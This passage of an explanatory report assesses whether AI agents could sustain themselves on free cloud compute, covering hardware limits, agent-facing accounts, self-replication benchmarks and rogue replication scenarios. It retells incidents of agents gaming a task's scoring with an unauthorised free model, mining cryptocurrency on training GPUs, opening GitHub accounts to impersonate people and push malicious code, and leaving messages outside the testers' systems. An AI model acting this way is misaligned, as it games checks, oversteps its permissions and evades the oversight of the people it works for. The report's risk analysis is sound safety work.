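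The largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, are far too big for a single T4. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Vast.ai's *August 2026 Product Update* (2026). It uses only some of them for each token, but all of them have to be in memory because the choice changes from token to token. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 GB, or the memory of 88 T4s. Even the server with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

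Dividing the model among 88 free chips would mean running 44 Kaggle sessions at once. Each account gets 30 hours a week, so keeping the sessions running continuously would take about 250 accounts. The model would also be slow, because each machine would hold only a few layers and every token would have to pass through all 44 machines. If each step took 30 milliseconds, mostly in transit, the model would need 1.3 seconds per token and 22 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. It could work on many answers at once, but an agent that has to read one answer before asking the next question would spend nearly all its time waiting.

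Paid GPU machines avoid this because they are near each other. AWS puts reserved machines close together on a very fast network, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Free machines are wherever each provider has room, and they communicate over the ordinary internet, often with a cap on data transfer. Google's free virtual machine includes 1 GB of outgoing data a month.

Training needs even more memory and communication. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the data used to adjust each one. A T4 can therefore train a model of about 1 billion parameters at most, which is tiny by current standards. If many machines train copies of such a model together, they have to combine their adjustments. Each exchange involves about 2 GB per machine, as much outgoing data as Google provides free in two months. An exchange takes 16 seconds on a one-gigabit-per-second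 connection, so exchanging after each of 100,000 training steps would take 18 days.

If machines exchanged results less often, say every 500 steps, all the transfers would take less than an hour. Researchers have trained models over ordinary internet connections in roughly this way, so slow links are less of an obstacle than they used to be. But this doesn't reduce the memory each machine needs, since each still has to hold its own copy of the model, and it works best when the machines stay available.

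Free machines don't stay available for long. Paperspace limits free sessions to six hours, and Kaggle and Colab limit them to 12. When Colab deletes a machine, the user loses any files not saved elsewhere. ZeroGPU limits each call to 60 seconds unless the app's developer changes the setting. The provider may also close the account or change the offer, as Oracle has done.

Interruptions matter much more when machines depend on one another. Suppose each free session has a 1% chance of ending early in any given hour. One machine would run for 12 hours without interruption about 89% of the time, but all 44 machines in the divided model would do so only about 0.5% of the time (0.99^528). The operator could keep spare machines ready, but that requires more accounts and time to load a new machine's share of the model.

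### What scattered machines are good for

Free machines suit work that splits into small, independent pieces that can be rerun if they fail. Examples include testing software, converting a large collection of files, rendering the frames of an animation, and training a small model many times with different settings. Cryptocurrency mining fits almost perfectly, since every guess is independent.

Free compute doesn't suit work that needs a single large memory, constant communication between machines, or a machine that never stops. That rules out training a leading AI model, serving one to customers, and running many ordinary business systems, such as a shop's main database. However, one small machine on a standing free tier can host a modest website for years.

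Whether free compute can handle a job depends on what each machine can do, not on the total number of processors. The 87,500 processors that GitHub lent to public projects in 2025 could have tried an enormous number of independent guesses, but they couldn't have run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, because each machine has 16 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU. GitHub valued that time at $184 million, which would have rented about 440 servers with eight H100s each for a year.

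### What an AI agent would need

How useful free compute is to an AI agent depends on where the model runs. Most agents are fairly simple programs that send requests to a model on its developer's computers and act on the answers. These programs spend much of their time waiting, so a small free machine can run them. One of the two on-demand Google services in the table above is designed to run agents, and its free allowance includes 50 processor-hours a month.

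Such an agent mainly needs tokens, which scattered accounts can supply because each request can go to a different account. The relays that resell AI access already work this way. But the amounts are small compared with what a busy agent uses. Cursor has seen a single half-hour request cost $100, as much as a dozen $8 trials. The thief who took METR's key used nearly $29,000 of free credits a day, and matching that would have taken about 3,600 fully used $8 trials every day. One well-funded key is worth more than a great many new accounts, and nobody has to open new accounts to use it.

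An AI that ran on its own copy of its weights would instead need enough large chips in one place for as long as it kept running. Trials and free notebooks don't provide that. Apart from what credits can buy, the free GPU with the most memory in Sarı's comparison is ZeroGPU's 96 GB option, which uses up the daily quota twice as fast and so runs for only two and a half minutes a day. A small model could run on a T4 for 30 hours a week, and small models keep improving, so this limit may matter less in time. For now, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a machine that no ordinary free account includes.

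A large promotional credit is the most likely way to get free use of a server big enough for Kimi K3. AWS rents one with eight B300s, which have about 2,300 GB of memory in total, for $112.32 an hour. AWS's top standard startup award of $200,000 would pay for 74 days on that server if the credit covered reserved machines.

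## Have AI agents used free compute on their own initiative?

Yes, though the known amounts are tiny. In a case METR documented in 2026, an AI model had instructions to use a second model through an account that had run out of credit. It found a free model online and used that instead. Agents also take free accounts fairly routinely now, because some cloud companies have begun offering accounts made for them. But no public report describes an agent that kept itself running on free compute, let alone one that obtained enough credit to rent a server that could run a leading model.

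An agent that can open an account won't necessarily do so unasked, and one that does so once may never get enough compute to matter. The evidence is best on whether agents can open accounts and worst on whether they get enough compute to matter.

### Can agents open accounts and get compute?

RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the model onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. One task is to buy compute from a cloud provider, and another is to pass a simple version of the identity checks that banks and payment companies use.

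The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and keep access to them. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously.

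RepliBench is only a rough guide to whether agents can get free compute. An agent needs no money to open a free account. But a provider that isn't charging the user has more reason to require a CAPTCHA or a phone verification code, and an agent that can buy a server might still fail those checks.

The scores are also more than a year old, and models have since become much better at the tasks that used to be hardest for them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that open models could break into simple targets and copy themselves there, and that the leading commercial models did so more often. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. These agents broke into machines rather than opening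 accounts, so the results don't show whether they could pass sign-up checks. But a model that can install itself on a machine it has broken into could presumably do the same on one it has rented or borrowed, if the machine is big enough.

### Accounts that providers offer to agents

At some providers, an agent no longer has to pass as a person. Cloudflare (2026) introduced temporary accounts for agents on June 19. If an agent tries to put a program online through Cloudflare's software without logging in, the software displays a message offering a temporary account, which the agent can take without a person's help. The program stays online for 60 minutes, after which Cloudflare deletes the account unless someone has signed in to claim it.

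*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, gives an example in which a user asks an agent for a very simple web program and tells it not to ask questions. The user doesn't mention accounts, but the agent takes a temporary one and publishes the program. In a sense the agent has used free compute on its own initiative, though the user wanted the program online and Cloudflare wanted the agent to have the account. Cloudflare's motive is commercial, since an agent that gets stuck at a sign-up form may go to another provider.

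The allowance is small. Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* lists one database of up to 100 MB, ten queues for passing messages between programs, and 1,000 files of up to 5 MiB each. The programs run when someone sends them a request, which suits a demonstration site better than a long calculation.

Cloudflare requires the agent's computer to do a calculation instead of asking for an email address or a card. In Cloudflare's example, the calculation takes 16 million steps, each starting from the previous result, so extra processors don't make it faster. An ordinary computer can probably finish in less than a minute, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at 5 cents per processor-hour. That wouldn't deter many abusers, so Cloudflare probably relies more on limiting how quickly it creates accounts and on its other abuse checks.

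The system that Cloudflare launched with Stripe in April involves people more than temporary accounts do. A user has to be signed in to Stripe and, according to Cloudflare, must accept its terms of service. With a temporary account, the agent accepts the terms by continuing, so nobody may have read them. The April announcement also offered $100,000 in Cloudflare credits to every new startup that incorporates through Stripe. An agent can't found a company without a person, but an agent working for one of these startups might have far more free compute than the $100 a month that Stripe lets it spend by default.

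More providers may let agents open accounts. Cloudflare helped the login company WorkOS launch auth.md, a method for doing this that any provider can adopt. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can now open a full AWS account from start to finish. It isn't clear whether accounts that agents open qualify for AWS's trial credit. If they do, the full $200 would buy about 4,000 processor-hours at 5 cents each, far more than an hour of hosting a small web program.

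### The account with no credit

The clearest case of an agent using free compute unasked comes from METR, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) retells it. The task required Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and gave it the password to an account that had no credit left. In its reasoning, Opus acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5, but noted that the scoring checked only its output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that.

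An account with no credit is the strictest possible budget. It prevented any spending, but Opus got access to a language model anyway.

80,000 Hours treats the case as cheating, which seems right, since Opus knew what the instructions required and counted on there being no check in the scoring. Many programmers would also try a free service if a paid one stopped working, and a user might be grateful for the substitution if the agent mentioned it. Even then, the substitution carries a practical risk, because whatever the agent sends to a free model goes to a company the user hasn't chosen and may know nothing about.

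One case can't show how common this is, but users and testers often give agents a limited amount of compute and expect them to finish before it runs out. 80,000 Hours considers this the main reason a model in mid-2026 might try to get extra resources.

### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

Another case resembles freejacking by an AI, except that the compute wasn't free. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, a model that writes code and uses software tools. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining.

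The researchers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured server. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had diverted some of the GPUs to mining, although it had not been prompted to do this and no task required it.

The agent used its owner's GPUs, which the team had set aside for training, and added to its owner's costs. No outside provider supplied free compute. Neither the agent nor the thief who used METR's key ran up a separate bill that would have alerted anyone. A security system first detected the mining.

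The paper's account of the incident doesn't say which currency the agent mined, how much it made or who controlled the wallet. If the agent didn't control it, it couldn't have spent the coins on more compute. The researchers describe the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error. The agent may have been trying to get money, or it may have been repeating something from the code it was trained on.

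### Accounts opened during a security test

In July 2026, agents in an AISI test opened real accounts without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges. AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action targeting real people or organisations on the live internet.

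In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It then created a second account and posed as another person who endorsed the code, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. A human maintainer rejected the code.

A GitHub account comes with free CI minutes, so the agent had acquired some free compute, though apparently only as a by-product of signing up for accounts to complete its challenge. AISI's summary doesn't mention any use of the minutes. The case does show that an agent can get through a real sign-up process at a large provider, which RepliBench's simplified tasks couldn't establish.

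Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted. If each run used a single model, these came from 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates don't apply to ordinary use, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and the filters were off.

As in the METR case, the agents sometimes had reason to think they couldn't succeed by permitted means. A mistake in some of the prompts led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

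*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. It isn't clear whether the services were free, so this anecdote is better evidence that agents sign up for services without being asked than that they look for free compute.

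### Could it add up to much?

In 2024, METR analysed how AI agents might run and copy themselves without human control, which it called rogue replication. In METR's scenario, a model's weights escape its developer's control, and copies of the model earn money through ordinary work or crimes such as email scams. The copies use the money to buy or rent GPUs, and keep running despite attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. But METR assumed that agents would pay for their compute, so their numbers could grow only if a copy earned more than it cost to run.

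*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the same economics. An agent pays for its model use, machines and storage out of its revenue, and once it has saved more than a copy of itself costs, it rents another machine and starts the copy there. The paper predicts that such agents will rely on cryptocurrency, because they have no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account.

Some sellers of compute accept cryptocurrency, so an agent buying from them may need money but little proof of who it is. A free trial requires no money, but the provider usually checks who is signing up. Free compute would therefore be most useful to an agent that is good at passing sign-up checks and bad at earning money.

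In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, a leading model, was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs, according to 80,000 Hours. Newer models may do better. But if agents learn to open accounts before they learn to make a profit, free compute could matter for a while as a substitute for income.

The amounts are a strong reason to doubt that it would get an agent very far. The number of accounts that an agent has at any moment is, on average,

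accounts held = accounts opened per day × days each one lasts

An agent that opens ten accounts a day and keeps each for three days has about 30 at any time. Cloudflare's temporary accounts last an hour, so the agent would need 24 a day to always have one, and would have to set everything up again each hour. Even thousands of small free machines can't do the work of one large AI server.

An agent already inside an AI company would also gain little from free tiers if it wanted to run copies of itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could have made these highly robust, though it expected that to change quickly. A researcher who tested Anthropic's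 systems thought an agent could get enough compute there to run about one copy of a leading model, which is more than any ordinary free account offers.

Free accounts may be more useful for a first step that needs hardly any compute, such as hosting the software of an agent whose model runs elsewhere. They also leave no payment record.

In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The accounts were useful as a place to leave things outside AISI's systems, rather than for processor time, and they outlasted the run in which the agent created them.

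It's harder to say how quickly providers close such accounts. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, but AISI had notified GitHub of the activity. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that GitHub would have found the account on its own.

### What would settle the question

Both views make predictions that providers and AI developers could check.

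| Evidence | Free compute matters if | It matters little if |
|---|---|---|
| How long accounts last when agents open them unasked | They often survive for weeks | Providers close most within hours |
| What agents do when their credit runs out | They often open new accounts, and replace the ones they lose | They usually stop or tell the user |
| What they run on free accounts | Copies of themselves, or software that keeps them going | Small websites and tests |
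| How serious incidents begin | Investigators often trace them back to free accounts | Agents start from their owner's machines or stolen access |

The second row would be the easiest to test. A researcher could repeat the task with the empty account several hundred times, using different models, and forbid outside services in half of the runs. The results would show how often agents use a free service, whether they admit it, and whether a plain instruction stops them. The researcher could also add a simulated provider that closes accounts after an hour, to see whether agents open new ones or give up.

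For the first row, Cloudflare probably already has useful data. It could publish how many temporary accounts expire unclaimed and how often the same agent immediately takes another. A high number of unclaimed accounts wouldn't be alarming, because many will be failed experiments. If the same program moved through a long chain of accounts and no person ever signed in, that would be much better evidence that an agent was keeping itself running on free compute.
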